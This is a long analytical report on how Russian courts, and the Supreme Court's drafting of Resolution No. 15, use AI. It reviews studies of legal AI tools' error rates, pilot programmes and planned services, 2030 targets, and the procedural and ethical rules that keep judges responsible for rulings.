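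This sentence is the only mention of AI in the resolution. It applies to the people taking part in a case and does not cover the use of AI by judges or their staff. Point 16 mentions an automated system that assigns appeal cases to judges, but the Plenum does not describe it as AI.

The wording is imprecise. In the Russian sentence, "obtained" modifies "facts", but people use AI to make or alter documents, images and recordings, from which the court then draws facts. The Code defines evidence as information about facts, so the Plenum probably meant AI-made evidence, as Fetisova had proposed. If Boris submits a recording of his father's voice that he cleaned up with AI, he should tell the court. It is less clear whether Anna must disclose that a chatbot added up her father's medical bills from genuine receipts.

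A legal argument written with a chatbot seems to fall outside the disclosure duty, because it is not information about facts. A lawyer who cites a clarification that an AI system made up would therefore not break the rule, at least as literally worded, although the judge could reject the argument. The Plenum does not require anyone to name the AI system they used or describe what it did. It sets no specific penalty for failing to disclose, and disclosure does not make the evidence inadmissible. The judge still has to decide whether the recording is reliable, and may need an expert's help.

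Some courts may already be asking for more. A November 2026 article on the news site Life.ru, *Российские суды начали требовать отчёты об использовании нейросетей*, reported that courts had begun asking claimants and defendants whether they had used AI to prepare procedural documents, and which materials they had made with it. These questions would cover the claim itself as well as the evidence. The article relied on the Telegram channel Baza, a weak source for a nationwide practice.

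## How can AI gather and process case law for court guidance, and where does it fail?

The Supreme Court has not described how its staff used AI for Resolution No. 15. In research of this kind, someone generally assembles a collection of rulings, and software then searches it, sorts the results by legal question, identifies what each court decided, looks for disagreements between courts and writes a summary with references. People can also do any of these steps, and the drafters may have used AI for only one or two.

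### Collecting and searching

If a ruling is left out of the collection, no later step can recover it. *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on Ukrainian law, uses 2,000 court decisions from an official register of 99.5 million. All 2,000 date from 2024 and are between 2,000 and 30,000 characters long. This selection is reasonable for a test, but a court that applied the same length limits to its own collection would lose short procedural orders and the longest judgments.

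Short orders matter a great deal for the preparation stage, but parties cannot appeal most of them separately, so a collection of higher-court rulings would contain few disputes about them. Even a complete set of the orders might reveal little more than which template each court uses. Smagina and Frolova (2025), legal scholars at the Southern Federal University, write in *Оптимизация стадии подготовки дел к судебному разбирательству…* that purely formal preparation orders are widespread.

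Older legal databases search for words. Newer systems can also search by meaning. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and the system returns the texts whose lists are closest to that of the question. This helps when courts use different words for the same problem. For example, Russian judges usually write about a missed "limitation period", but in labour disputes they write about the "period for going to court", so a search for the first phrase alone would miss the labour cases.

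A search can return a ruling that seems to match but comes from another jurisdiction or period, or applies only under special conditions (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025, *Hallucination-Free?*). Searching by meaning doesn't always work better than a standard keyword search. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found that keyword search led to fewer answers with unsupported claims when GPT-5 wrote the answers, but searching by meaning did better with the older GPT-4.

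A search that returns more documents may miss fewer rulings, but the irrelevant documents it adds can make a model's answers less accurate. The Russian company Yandex describes a test of this effect in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one of its language models. Its researchers asked the model factual questions and added documents that did not contain the answers. Scores fell by 30–40%. After they trained the model on examples with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10%.

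Sorting can also lose rulings. Courts usually record whether a case is civil or criminal, so software can group cases by type fairly easily. Grouping them by legal question is harder, because one ruling may deal with a missed deadline, a missing defendant and an expert report. If a program gives each ruling only one label, it will leave this one out of two of the three groups where it belongs.

### Working out what a court decided

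A Russian judgment sets out the claim and the objections before the court's own reasons. An appeal ruling also recounts the lower court's conclusions, sometimes before overturning them. The software has to distinguish the court's own view from those of the parties and the lower court.

Magesh and colleagues found that commercial tools often failed at this with American cases. The research tool from Westlaw, a large legal database, stated that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, but the court had rejected the argument. In other answers, the tool stated the opposite of what a court had held. A rival product, Lexis+ AI, described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a ruling that had struck the law down. A quick check would not expose these mistakes, because the rulings exist and concern the right subject.

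Ukraine's Supreme Court already uses AI to pick out the main conclusions of rulings for its database of legal positions, according to the newspaper Закон і Бізнес in *У ВС нагадали, що судді не можуть перекласти на ШІ…* (2026). Judges at the conference covered in the article warned that an AI answer may contain a mistake or leave out an important circumstance, and that a judge must check it against the original.

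The software finds conflicts by comparing the positions it has extracted, so a misread ruling can create a false conflict or hide a real one. It must also account for each court's rank and the date of its ruling. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which Lexis+ AI described a point of employment law as unsettled, although a recent binding ruling had settled it and the contrary rulings were older and came from lower courts. For court guidance, presenting a minority view as settled law is probably a worse mistake, because it gives the drafter no reason to look further.

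### Summaries and references

Models are especially unreliable when they cite case law from memory. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the references to precedents in model answers were false, compared with 14.8% of references to laws. These figures include real sources that a model misquoted. One likely reason is that a law appears in many texts, while an ordinary ruling may appear in only one.

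Language models can misquote even Russian statutes. Yandex's researchers gave the numbers of articles in Russian laws to a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant, and it reproduced the text correctly in only 6% of cases. Yandex then added legal codes to its training data, but the result shows why a legal tool should fetch the text of a law instead of relying on the model's memory.

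A program can catch an invented ruling by looking up its number. Checking whether a real ruling supports the sentence that cites it is much harder. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a reliable legal claim needs a source that supports it for the right court, date and stage of proceedings. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the checker has to go back to the source to notice them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), which concerns summaries of witness testimony, assumes that models will make mistakes and tries to show the human checker what a summary left out or got wrong.

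### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a collection holds 5,000 rulings, and 200 of them concern excuses for missing the deadline to sue. A search tool finds 90% of the relevant rulings, so it finds 180 and misses 20. If 80% of its results are relevant, it returns 225 rulings in all, and 45 of them are about something else.

A reader who opens all 225 rulings can discard the 45 wrong results but never sees the 20 missing ones, which are among the 4,775 that the tool did not return.

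How much this matters depends on which rulings are missing. If they resemble the rest, the drafters lose little. But suppose 170 of the 200 rulings reject a certain excuse and 30 accept it, and the courts that accept it word their rulings unusually. If 18 of the 20 missing rulings come from that smaller group, the drafters see 168 rulings against the excuse and 12 for it. A view found in 15% of the rulings now appears in less than 7%, and the drafters could easily dismiss it as a few outliers.

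*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that lawyers have well-established methods for assessing the reliability of document review in litigation. A common one, reading a random sample of what the software rejected, could be used to look for the missing rulings here. A sample of 500 would contain about two of them on average, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of containing none.

A second search by a different method takes less reading. Suppose it finds 150 relevant rulings, 135 of which the first search had already found. That 90% overlap suggests that the first search caught about 90% of all the relevant rulings. The drafters also gain 15 rulings they didn't have. But the estimate is too high if both searches tend to miss the same oddly worded rulings, which seems likely.

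### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The largest recent studies cover American and European law. *VLAIR* (2025), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, is the most useful for comparing AI with people because lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI.

| Study | What it tested | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three commercial research tools from 2024, with GPT-4 for comparison | Over 200, on US law | The commercial tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time; the best was accurate on 65% of questions |
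| Vals AI | Three legal products and ChatGPT, in July 2025 | 200, on US law | Accuracy of 78–81%; overall scores of 74–78%, against 69% for lawyers |
| Das and colleagues | Eight combinations of a search method and a language model | 317, on EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code | Between 8% and 48% of answers had at least one unsupported claim |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Vals AI's overall score also reflects the quality of the sources and the clarity of the writing. Das and colleagues counted an answer as faulty if even one of its claims lacked support, so long answers were more likely to fail. Their best combination, GPT-5 with keyword search, had an unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection, although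 only 1.5% of its claims lacked support. Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. At a rate of 1.5%, a research memo with 400 claims would contain about six unsupported ones.

The results also depend on the questions. On 142 further questions written by a legal expert, the same combination made unsupported claims in 23% of answers on data protection and 34% on civil law. GPT-4 with search by meaning did best on this set, with 4% and 9%. Choosing a tool for court guidance from one published ranking would be unwise.

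Vals AI's results are the strongest case for using these tools. The AI products scored higher than the lawyers on three quarters of the questions. Part of the difference may come from style, since the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost points for leaving things out. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thinks they had an advantage where the work needed context and judgment. Nearly all the participants did worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the products perform.

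Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and today's error rates are probably lower. But none of the headline figures measures whether a tool finds every important line of rulings. The drafters of a resolution need that coverage most, because the Plenum has to know about the courts that disagree, while a lawyer answering a client may need only one good authority.

A question that contains a false assumption can also lead AI to a wrong answer. Das and colleagues included such questions, for example about a public register that EU data protection law doesn't require. GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in almost a third of its answers to the expert's questions of this kind. In a Russian example from Roman Yankovsky's guide for lawyers, *Использование искусственного интеллекта в работе юриста* (2025), a chatbot was asked when a court may require a party's representative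 to show a certificate of further training. It listed three situations, although there are none. A drafter who asks why courts follow a proposed rule, without first checking whether they do, could likewise get a confident answer even if they don't.

### Tests on Russian law

There is much less evidence on Russian law. For *Possibility of Using Publicly Available Neural Networks in Criminal Proceedings*, Spiridonov (2026) gave six public AI systems two criminal law problems in November 2025. He based both on real practice and worked out the correct answers in advance.

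In the first problem, police caught a man driving drunk after an earlier conviction for the same offence. The conviction had expired 19 days before, so he had not committed the crime of repeat drunk driving. None of the systems got this fully right, although Spiridonov's instructions named the 2022 Plenum resolution that contains the rule. After he gave them the text of the relevant point, ChatGPT, Claude and YandexGPT reached the right result, but Perplexity, GigaChat and DeepSeek still did not.

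Spiridonov concludes that such models cannot find the Plenum's positions by themselves. This goes too far for an experiment with two problems. The second problem also depended on Plenum clarifications, and ChatGPT and Claude solved it without seeing the text. But the first problem does show that a system may fail to use the right clarification, or may misapply it even when given the text.

Larger Russian tests are still at an early stage. *TenetBench* (2026), a set of test questions on professional ethics, cites two of them. One has 846 tasks, none of which had passed expert review by late August 2026. The other ranks models on 30 cases from Russian court practice, but its prompts and expected reasoning are not public. A Russian court choosing a tool would have to do much of the testing itself.

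### A model for preparing cases

The model that Smagina and Frolova describe is much closer to the subject of Resolution No. 15. A team of lawyers and engineers at their university built it to help judges prepare cases. For a given type of case, it works out what claimants usually ask for, who usually takes part and what evidence the court usually needs. It then puts these into a template for a preparation order, which the judge can edit.

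The team collected 6,000 rulings from 2004 to 2023 on the demolition of unauthorised buildings and chose 200 "ideal" ones by hand. These had survived review by several courts, named the right participants and evidence, and gave sound reasons. The team labelled the claimant, defendant, third parties, claim, case number and evidence in the texts and trained the model to recognise them. The model uses BERT, an older kind of language model that analyses text but does not write it, with an extra layer that takes account of the order of the labels.

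In tests, the model identified these items with 77.5% accuracy for individual tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.1% for whole sentences. Smagina and Frolova regard the results as proof that the approach works. The results are promising, but they measure only whether the model recognised items in a ruling, not whether the finished template names the people and evidence that a new case needs. The test set was also small. The team kept 20% of the data for testing, which would be about 40 rulings if they split the 200 ideal ones.

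The model accepted at most 512 tokens at a time, a page or two of Russian text, so it had to process a long judgment in pieces. That limit is already out of date, because *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents* (Litvak, 2026) describes a Russian legal model that accepts 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many.

The main problem is that the template contains what is typical, and a longer limit would not solve this. In a demolition case, the template probably covers the landowner and the local authority, but it may leave out a bank with a mortgage on the building if few earlier cases involved one. Judges need the most help with such unusual participants. The age of the rulings is also a concern, because one that was ideal in 2006 may not be a good model after so many amendments to the Civil Procedure Code.

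Smagina and Frolova also write that the model proved generally applicable to other kinds of civil case, but they give no figures for this. Nothing links their model to the Supreme Court's work on Resolution No. 15.

### The promise that court AI will not hallucinate

Kunev, the head of the Supreme Court's AI centre, was optimistic about such tools in October 2026. РАПСИ summarised him as saying that AI in court work will not hallucinate and will "highlight" for the Supreme Court the positions that need clarification. In the remarks it quotes directly, he was more careful, saying that if a neural network doesn't find an answer, "it makes one up", and that the Court is planning for this risk from the start.

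His safeguards would help. He wants someone to check what the AI cites and the systems to work from official sources, meaning verified Supreme Court decisions that have taken effect. Checking citations against the Court's own database could remove nearly all invented rulings. If "will not hallucinate" means only that the AI will not invent rulings, the Court could come close to keeping that promise.

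On current evidence, the promise is not realistic in the wider sense. The commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested also had large legal databases, yet they still misread rulings they had found, which Kunev's explanation does not cover. His checks would catch many of these mistakes if people opened the rulings, but that would take much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The closed network he also wants would protect confidential data but would not make the answers more accurate.

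The plan to find questions that need clarification is more convincing. For example, software could detect that higher courts in several regions keep overturning judgments because the trial judge left out an heir. People at the Supreme Court would then read the rulings and decide whether the law was unclear or the judges had been careless. They would lose a few hours if it turned out to be a false alarm.

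Such a system would be weaker at finding problems that nobody appeals, so it would miss many disputes from the preparation stage. It would miss more if the Court used only its own decisions as sources. That restriction makes sense for a tool that judges use to look up the law, but to find out where district courts disagree, the Court has to include their rulings, including those with mistakes.

### What people would catch

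Expert drafters should catch the crudest mistakes. They know the Civil Procedure Code well, so an invented article or a rule that contradicts the Code would stand out, and they can look up a suspicious ruling in a minute. A misread ruling that supports what they already believe is more dangerous, because they may well check only the results that surprise them.

Consulting regional courts on the draft is a better way to find case law that a search missed, because a court can object to a point that ignores its practice. This works only if the draft reaches that court and the point is specific enough to conflict with how its judges rule. A vague point may draw no objection because each court can read it as support for its own practice.

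Debate in the Plenum can also expose a gap in a draft. In April, Fetisova raised the subject of evidence made with AI, which she could see was missing because such evidence had become familiar in court. She would have found it much harder to notice, for example, that a point on expert examinations rested on only 180 of the 200 rulings.

The mistakes most likely to survive review are therefore plausible but wrong claims about how courts usually rule. Suppose a research memo states that courts "as a rule" reject an excuse, but courts in two distant regions have accepted it and do not reply to the consultation. The experts find the rule sensible, the other courts recognise their own practice, and the Plenum votes for it. The rule may still be a good one, and the Plenum could have preferred it after considering both views, but here it would have adopted the rule without hearing the reasons for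 accepting the excuse.

Staff who read rulings without AI can make the same mistake, and a tired person using keyword search may miss more than 20 of 200 rulings. With or without AI, the Court could reduce the risk by circulating the list of rulings with the draft. A judge could then see if the list had no rulings from their region.

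## How widely do Russian courts use AI, and what is planned?

Some Russian courts had used automated tools for years when Gorshkov told the Plenum in April 2026 that AI had helped with research. Krasnov approved the Supreme Court's plan for AI only in September. By early December, courts in 21 regions were testing software that transcribes recordings of hearings. Russia counts 89 regions, including the Ukrainian territory it has annexed. Most of the tools that would change how judges work on cases were still prototypes or plans.

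| Status in early December 2026 | Tools |
|---|---|
| In regular use | Document templates, some automatic drafting and a voice assistant in Moscow's lowest courts; five language models at the Supreme Court, for tasks it has not described |
| On trial | Transcription of hearings in 21 regions; case analysis and checks of rulings; four language models |
| Shown as prototypes | Help for people going to court; tools for reading case files and finding the Supreme Court's positions |
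| Planned | Access to AI services for all courts; hints for people filing claims; a new information system called "Digital Justice" |

### The workload

Krasnov told Putin and the judges at their meeting on 19 February 2026 that Russian courts decided more than 34 million cases in 2025 (Supreme Court, *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год*, 2026). The average justice of the peace had 490 cases a month, or about 23 per working day, which allows some 20 minutes for each. Many of them are probably orders that the judge issues from documents alone, which should leave more time for contested cases.

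Krasnov said the formal treatment of routine cases often results directly from overload. More than 3,500 judges' posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Overload is the best argument for AI in the courts, since a judge with 20 minutes per case can hardly read a long file, and software that finds the important page would help.

The courts' workload was already falling for reasons other than AI. In 2025, the number of civil cases fell by almost 23%, or 6.8 million, and the number of administrative cases fell by a third. Krasnov partly attributed the decline to a new procedure for collecting tax debts from individuals out of court. Such a procedure keeps whole cases from reaching judges, while AI can only shorten the work on each case.

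Krasnov spoke only briefly about AI in his February speech. He said it could help process large amounts of data and generate documents, but was not an end in itself. He also raised the idea of an electronic case file in which neural networks could analyse digital evidence, and said the Court's staff had been told to study the possibilities and draw up a phased plan. Gorshkov made his remark to the Plenum two months later. The drafters of Resolution No. 15 were therefore using AI while the Court was still deciding what it wanted to use the technology for.

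### What Moscow's lowest courts already use

Российская газета reported in October 2026 that some courts have used AI for several years and that Moscow's justices of the peace have got the furthest. According to the newspaper, their courts introduced audio and video recording of hearings in 2019, a system for tracking fines in 2020, a document builder in 2021 and a voice assistant in 2023. In 2024 they added a system that drafts documents in administrative cases and puts people's names into the right grammatical form, since Russian names change their endings depending on their role in a sentence.

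Much of this list isn't what most people now mean by AI. Recording hearings and tracking fines don't require AI, and ordinary software with grammar rules can handle most names. The drafting system may use a language model or only fill in a form.

Any figure for the share of courts that "use AI" therefore means little unless whoever gives it explains what counts as use. It could include both a court with software that handles the grammatical endings of names and a court where a language model drafts rulings, though only the second raises serious questions about who decided the case.

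### The regional trials

The newer trials began in ten regions, including St Petersburg, the regions around St Petersburg and Moscow, Karelia on the Finnish border, Irkutsk in Siberia and Amur in the Far East. Российская газета reported that software transcribed more than 6,900 hours of recordings.

Transcription software recognises what participants say at a hearing and drafts the record, which court secretaries otherwise have to write up themselves. Kunev, the head of the Court's AI centre, expects this to cut the work from hours to minutes, РАПСИ reported. That is plausible for the first draft, but someone still has to check it against the recording. A higher court may later rely on the record to see what a witness said, and one missed "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer. If the person checking listens to the whole recording again, much of the time saved is lost.

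The 6,900 hours measure how much audio the software processed, not how accurately. They are also a small amount for a country of Russia's size. If hearings average half an hour, which is only a guess, they cover about 14,000 hearings.

Krasnov said judges in these trials could also use AI to analyse cases quickly and to check rulings against the Supreme Court's legal positions. Such a check could help in Anna's dispute over the will, for example. If the judge drafted a decision without adding Viktor, the software could point to the part of Resolution No. 15 on missing defendants.

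The same tool could also flag a problem that doesn't exist, or miss a real one because it had not found the relevant clarification. Whether judges should rely on it would depend on how often it makes these errors, and Российская газета gives no figures for these two uses.

The trials have since entered a second stage, with 11 more regions. These include Dagestan, Chuvashia, Krasnodar and Tyumen, as well as Crimea and Sevastopol, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. The 21-region trial that Kunev described in October was for transcription, though some of those regions may also be using AI to check judges' rulings.

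### The four language models

On 5 September 2026, Krasnov told a forum of chief justices from the BRICS countries in New Delhi that Russian regions were piloting four large language models. He said the models were "intensively" learning from the Supreme Court's legal positions and from influential rulings on questions that matter to citizens and business (РИА Новости, 2026, *Российские суды начали применять четыре разные модели ИИ, заявил Краснов*). He wanted neural networks to make case law more uniform, remove logical contradictions, prevent judicial errors and make the courts more predictable.

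He did not name the models or say what the courts used them for. It is also unclear whether these are the systems used in the ten-region trials, because a language model would suit case analysis, but transcribing a hearing requires speech recognition, which is a different kind of AI.

"Learning" could also mean either that developers trained the models further on the Court's texts or that they connected the models to a database of those texts. The difference matters when the law changes, because a model trained on texts from before May 2026 could keep repeating the 2008 resolution, while staff could quickly remove that resolution from a database.

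The only result Krasnov reported was that judges were ready to use such tools and saw "huge potential" in them. Their opinion matters because they won't use a tool they dislike, but they may like one because it saves time, whether or not its answers are right. To choose between four models, the Court would need to give them all the same cases and have experts mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Krasnov did not mention such a test, though the Court may have run one.

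The five models that the Supreme Court itself uses, according to РАПСИ, may include these four or be a different set.

Russian-made systems are the most likely candidates. According to the Supreme Court's account of his speech at the same forum, Krasnov said that no BRICS country's courts should depend on technology platforms outside that country's control. He also said that AI in the future "Digital Justice" system would be based on Russian hardware and software, РАПСИ reported. Neither remark rules out running a foreign model with downloadable weights on Russian computers, because a court can do that without sending data abroad.

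### The Concept and its timetable

Krasnov had approved the Concept two days before the forum, as Order No. 59-P. Nekrasova describes it as a long, general document that sets out goals, principles and directions of work in great detail.

The IT news site CNews (2026) reported in *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* that the Court planned to set up an AI centre in the third quarter of 2026. Krasnov's statement to the BRICS forum that the centre existed shows that the Court kept to this schedule. The next steps are an audit of how courts work and the choice of a technical solution. A pilot project should follow in the first quarter of 2027, and all courts should have access to the AI services in the second quarter.

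The courts were already running trials in 21 regions in the autumn of 2026, so this pilot must be new, presumably testing the services chosen after the audit. If it runs until the end of March, the Court will have only three months to measure the results, correct what went wrong and connect every court in the country. Krasnov said in New Delhi that expanding technology in such a sensitive field requires careful work in stages.

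The Court can probably meet the deadline in a narrow sense, because "access" may mean only a login for each judge, but the services may not be good by then. CNews noted that the budget had not been specified.

### Tools for people going to court

Kunev described a service that would check a claim while the claimant is still preparing it. It would look for missing documents, mistakes in the court fee and signs that the claimant has chosen the wrong court. Someone suing for a debt might learn, for example, that they had not attached proof of sending the debtor a demand for payment. Courts can now refuse or return a claim for such formal defects, and the claimant has to start again.

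This is one of the more promising ideas in the plan. The software can check most of these points against fixed rules, and the claimant sees the hint and can correct it. A wrong hint would usually waste some of their time, but it could do more harm if the deadline for suing was near.

According to Российская газета, AI will also help people assess their prospects in a case. This is a much harder task. Resolution No. 15 forbids judges to predict the winner when they try to reconcile the parties, so it would be odd if a service run by the courts estimated a claimant's chances before the case began. A bad forecast would also be hard to detect, because someone wrongly told that they will lose may never sue, and then no higher court would see the mistake.

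### Tools for judges

According to *В РФ искусственный интеллект почти полностью возьмёт на себя анализ доказательств…* (Агентство Политических Новостей, 2026), which cites Коммерсантъ, the planned services would write a short summary of the claim for the judge, restate each side's position and build a chronology from the case file. The services would also search for similar cases and compare a draft decision with the Supreme Court's positions.

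Kunev gave an example of how this should work in a large case. If two documents contain different dates for the same obligation, the system points out the discrepancy to the judge and has to identify the documents and passages. This is consistent with retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets the judge check the discrepancy quickly. But a judge who trusts the list of contradictions may stop looking for others.

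Another planned tool would support decisions with information on legislation, clarifications and similar cases, including the punishments courts have imposed. Kunev said that this material would be only an opinion on the permissible range, and that a punishment isn't right for a particular person just because it is common. He is right about that, but seeing the usual punishment can influence a busy judge even if it isn't binding.

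Press accounts sometimes go further than Kunev did. The radio station Говорит Москва, citing Коммерсантъ, reported in *«Ъ»: к 2030 году более 90% судей в РФ будут применять* that AI would "almost entirely" take over the analysis of evidence. In Kunev's account, the system points out a discrepancy and only the judge decides what it means for the dispute. The two accounts conflict if "analysis" includes deciding which witness to believe, but not if it means only finding and arranging what is in the file. Говорит Москва also says that AI is to assist judges, not replace them.

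### Will AI prepare judicial acts within three years?

CNews put this claim in its headline. According to the article, the AI services are assistants and a human makes the final decision. The headline could easily mislead readers into thinking that AI will be deciding cases by 2030, because "judicial acts" are the decisions and orders that courts issue.

The headline is partly true, because the Concept does provide for AI to draft documents in whole or in part. *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ как инструмент для работы*, Olga Ananyeva's 2026 report for the news service Вести, which had seen the Concept, states that AI may generate 30–50% of draft procedural documents by 2030. Even at the top of that range, people will still produce half of the drafts without AI. Procedural documents also include simple orders, such as those setting a hearing date, which are much easier to draft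 than a judgment on a contested will. The courts could reach 30% with simple orders alone.

A fairer headline would have been "AI will draft up to half of the courts' documents, and judges will check them." Kunev said the judge must check the legal references in a draft and confirm that the case file supports every fact in it.

It is doubtful how well checking the drafts will work at 490 cases a month. Checking every fact means going back to the file, which is the work the draft was supposed to avoid, so a judge who checks properly will save less time than the plan assumes. Without that check, the judge will be signing a text that nobody has verified. Simple cases with short files are the exception, because a judge can check everything in them quickly.

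Российская газета reports a related concern about "conveyor-belt justice" in some regions, where deadlines and statistics have come to matter more than the substance of a case. The Court wants to correct this. AI could help if judges spend the time they save on difficult cases, but it could equally lead courts to rush through cases even faster.

### The targets for 2030

Парламентская газета also reported a target for more than 95% of judges to use AI services regularly by 2030. The target covers any kind of use, so judges might count if their secretaries receive automatic minutes or if they read an AI summary of every claim. The courts could therefore reach 95% mainly through transcription, with little change in how judges decide cases.

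According to Ananyeva, the Concept also envisages simple cases moving 20–30% faster, so a case that now takes 60 days would take 42 to 48. But those 60 days include time for the parties to receive documents and respond, as well as time for drafting and reading. Software can't shorten the parties' time much without limiting their right to prepare.

The third target is a 15–20% fall in overturned decisions and complaints. Krasnov said in February that higher courts overturn or change no more than 5% of rulings. A fall of that size from 5% would bring the share to 4–4.25%. A change that small could have a cause other than AI, such as the law that made the Plenum's clarifications "guiding" in September 2026.

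A fall in reversals would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that trial judges make fewer mistakes or that appeal judges miss more of them. The second could happen if both use the same system to look up the Supreme Court's positions and so make the same mistakes. The Court could check which is happening by having experts review a random sample of decisions that nobody overturned.

Almost all of these numbers come from the Court. Its leaders supplied the caseload, the number of language models and the number of regions in the transcription trial, and the press repeated them. That is no reason to think they are false, and the caseload comes from routine court statistics. But the Court is promoting the programme, so it has more reason to publish how many hours the software transcribed than how many words it got wrong.

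### "Digital Justice"

AI tools that read case files need the files in digital form. Krasnov said in February that the federal courts of general jurisdiction received more than 12.5 million electronic submissions in 2025, and the arbitrazh (commercial) courts more than 17.5 million. Yet only about 1.8 million of the 34 million cases that courts decided that year were economic disputes. The arbitrazh courts are evidently well ahead in electronic filing compared with the courts of general jurisdiction, which have to apply Resolution No. 15.

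On 13 November 2026, Krasnov approved a second plan, for the digital transformation of the whole court system, in a Supreme Court order (*Приказ Верховного Суда Российской Федерации от 13 ноября 2026 г. № 73-П*, 2026). According to CNews (*Власти наотрез отказались от неудавшейся системы «Правосудие»…*, 2026), the plan introduces the idea of a "digital court case" and a new state information system, "Digital Justice". The new system would replace the courts' present one, Pravosudie ("Justice"), which CNews calls a failure that cost billions in its headline.

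On 24 November, the Plenum adopted a bill on "Digital Justice". РАПСИ reported that the system would bring federal courts and justices of the peace into one information space, handle their paperwork and exchanges with parties and state bodies, and make it possible to introduce AI. Pravosudie cannot provide all of these functions. Krasnov also wants to connect the new system to Gosuslugi, the state portal for public services.

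Parliament still has to pass the bill, and the system then has to be built, so "Digital Justice" is unlikely to be running in every court by the second quarter of 2027, when all courts are supposed to have AI services. The first services will probably have to work with Pravosudie or separately from it, and the courts may have to move them to "Digital Justice" later.

The fate of Pravosudie is a reason for caution about the whole programme. Connecting thousands of courts with different equipment and habits is a hard problem even without AI, and a better language model doesn't solve it. But a single system would give the Supreme Court access to rulings from all courts in one place, which it needs for research on future clarifications.

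### From the October session to AI Journey

The work in the autumn of 2026 included training. On 28 October the Supreme Court reported on a session at the corporate university of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and a major developer of AI. Krasnov attended with German Gref, the bank's head, and with judges, court staff and the heads of lower courts. Kunev spoke about the Concept, and Sberbank's experts described how government bodies use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The participants could then try AI products on tasks from their own work.

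Krasnov said that a judge could no longer be an "active arbiter" without a professional command of digital tools. The phrase recalls the more active judge of Resolution No. 15, but much of his speech was about defending against the misuse of AI. He warned that criminals use it to falsify digital evidence, deceive businesses and abuse their legal rights. A judge who has never seen what these tools can produce will find it harder to doubt a forged recording, so the training is useful even to judges who never use AI to write rulings.

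The session also shows that Sberbank is close to the programme. The bank organises AI Journey, the conference where the Court showed its tools around the beginning of December. It would be an obvious supplier, although the Court's report does not name the products the judges tried or announce a contract. If the Court is considering GigaChat, Sberbank's language model, it should first test the model on tasks like Spiridonov's drunk-driving problem, which GigaChat failed.

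The Court showed tools for judges and for people applying to the courts at its AI Journey stand, РАПСИ reported, citing the Court's press service. The judges' tools worked with case materials, searched for and analysed the Supreme Court's positions, and automated routine tasks. The press service called them prototypes and gave no figures on how well they performed. The pilot planned for early 2027 should be more informative than a demonstration, which can rely on examples chosen by a tool's makers, because judges will bring their own cases, including badly scanned files and disputes that fit no template.

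## What rules apply to AI in Russian courts, and who answers for errors?

A Russian judge who uses AI is responsible for the ruling as if they had written every word. This follows mostly from general rules that parliament wrote before language models existed. The Concept adds limits for the courts' own AI services, but it is a plan that the Chief Justice approved, not a law. No known rule requires a court to disclose that it used AI, whether in an ordinary case or in preparing a Plenum resolution.

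### The procedure code and judicial ethics

Under Article 67 of the Civil Procedure Code, judges weigh evidence according to their own conviction, after examining it fully and directly. Article 195 requires a judgment to rest only on evidence that the court examined at the hearing. Neither article prohibits judges from using software. But if the judge in Anna's dispute over the will read only an AI summary of her father's medical records, it would be hard to call that direct examination.

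The Code is less strict about drafting. Article 47.1 lets a judge's assistant prepare draft rulings, though the assistant may not decide the case. A judge can therefore lawfully sign a text that someone else wrote, and it would be odd if a draft became unlawful only because a language model produced it. The comparison is limited because an assistant, unlike a language model, is a civil servant who must keep case information confidential and can be disciplined for careless work. The judge therefore has to do more of the checking when a model writes the draft.

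Judges must also keep their deliberations secret, and an appeal court must overturn a civil judgment if they do not. A judge who typed their thoughts about a case into a public chatbot would be sending those thoughts to an outside company. It is unclear whether an appeal court would treat this as a breach, because parliament wrote the rule with people in mind.

The Code of Judicial Ethics, which the national congress of judges adopted in 2012, requires judges to be independent, impartial and competent. Signing a ruling that cites invented case law would be hard to reconcile with the duty of competence. The Council of Judges, which represents the judiciary between congresses, does not seem to have published binding rules on language models. Scottish Legal News reported that Viktor Momotov, the council's former chair, cited figures suggesting that about 35% of courts were using AI in some capacity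 by May 2025, 16 months before the Concept. Those uses may include very simple tools.

### The Concept's limits

According to Life.ru, the Concept requires people to check what the AI produces and leaves the final decision in every case to the judge. The systems must run on Russian technology in a closed network, and the Concept does not provide for public AI services in court work. A separate section covers the risks of invented laws and rulings, leaks of personal data, cyberattacks, dependence on foreign products, weaker judicial independence, and resistance from judges.

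In September, Krasnov called AI a tool in the judge's hands and not a judge, РИА Новости reported. On 1 December he repeated the main principle, that the final decision always remains with a human. Olga Tisen, rector of the Russian State University of Justice, has said the same, according to Российская газета.

This principle is clear but covers only the last step, the judge's decision. By then, software may already have selected the precedents, summarised the claim and pointed out some contradictions in the file but not others. The judge would still decide the case, but based on material the software had selected.

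Krasnov set a more demanding standard in an October interview with Коммерсантъ, which Вести quoted. He said that if AI proposes a legal position and cites case law for it, the judge must look for errors and independently assess whether the recommendation is justified. He said judges should also be able to disagree with AI and give professional reasons.

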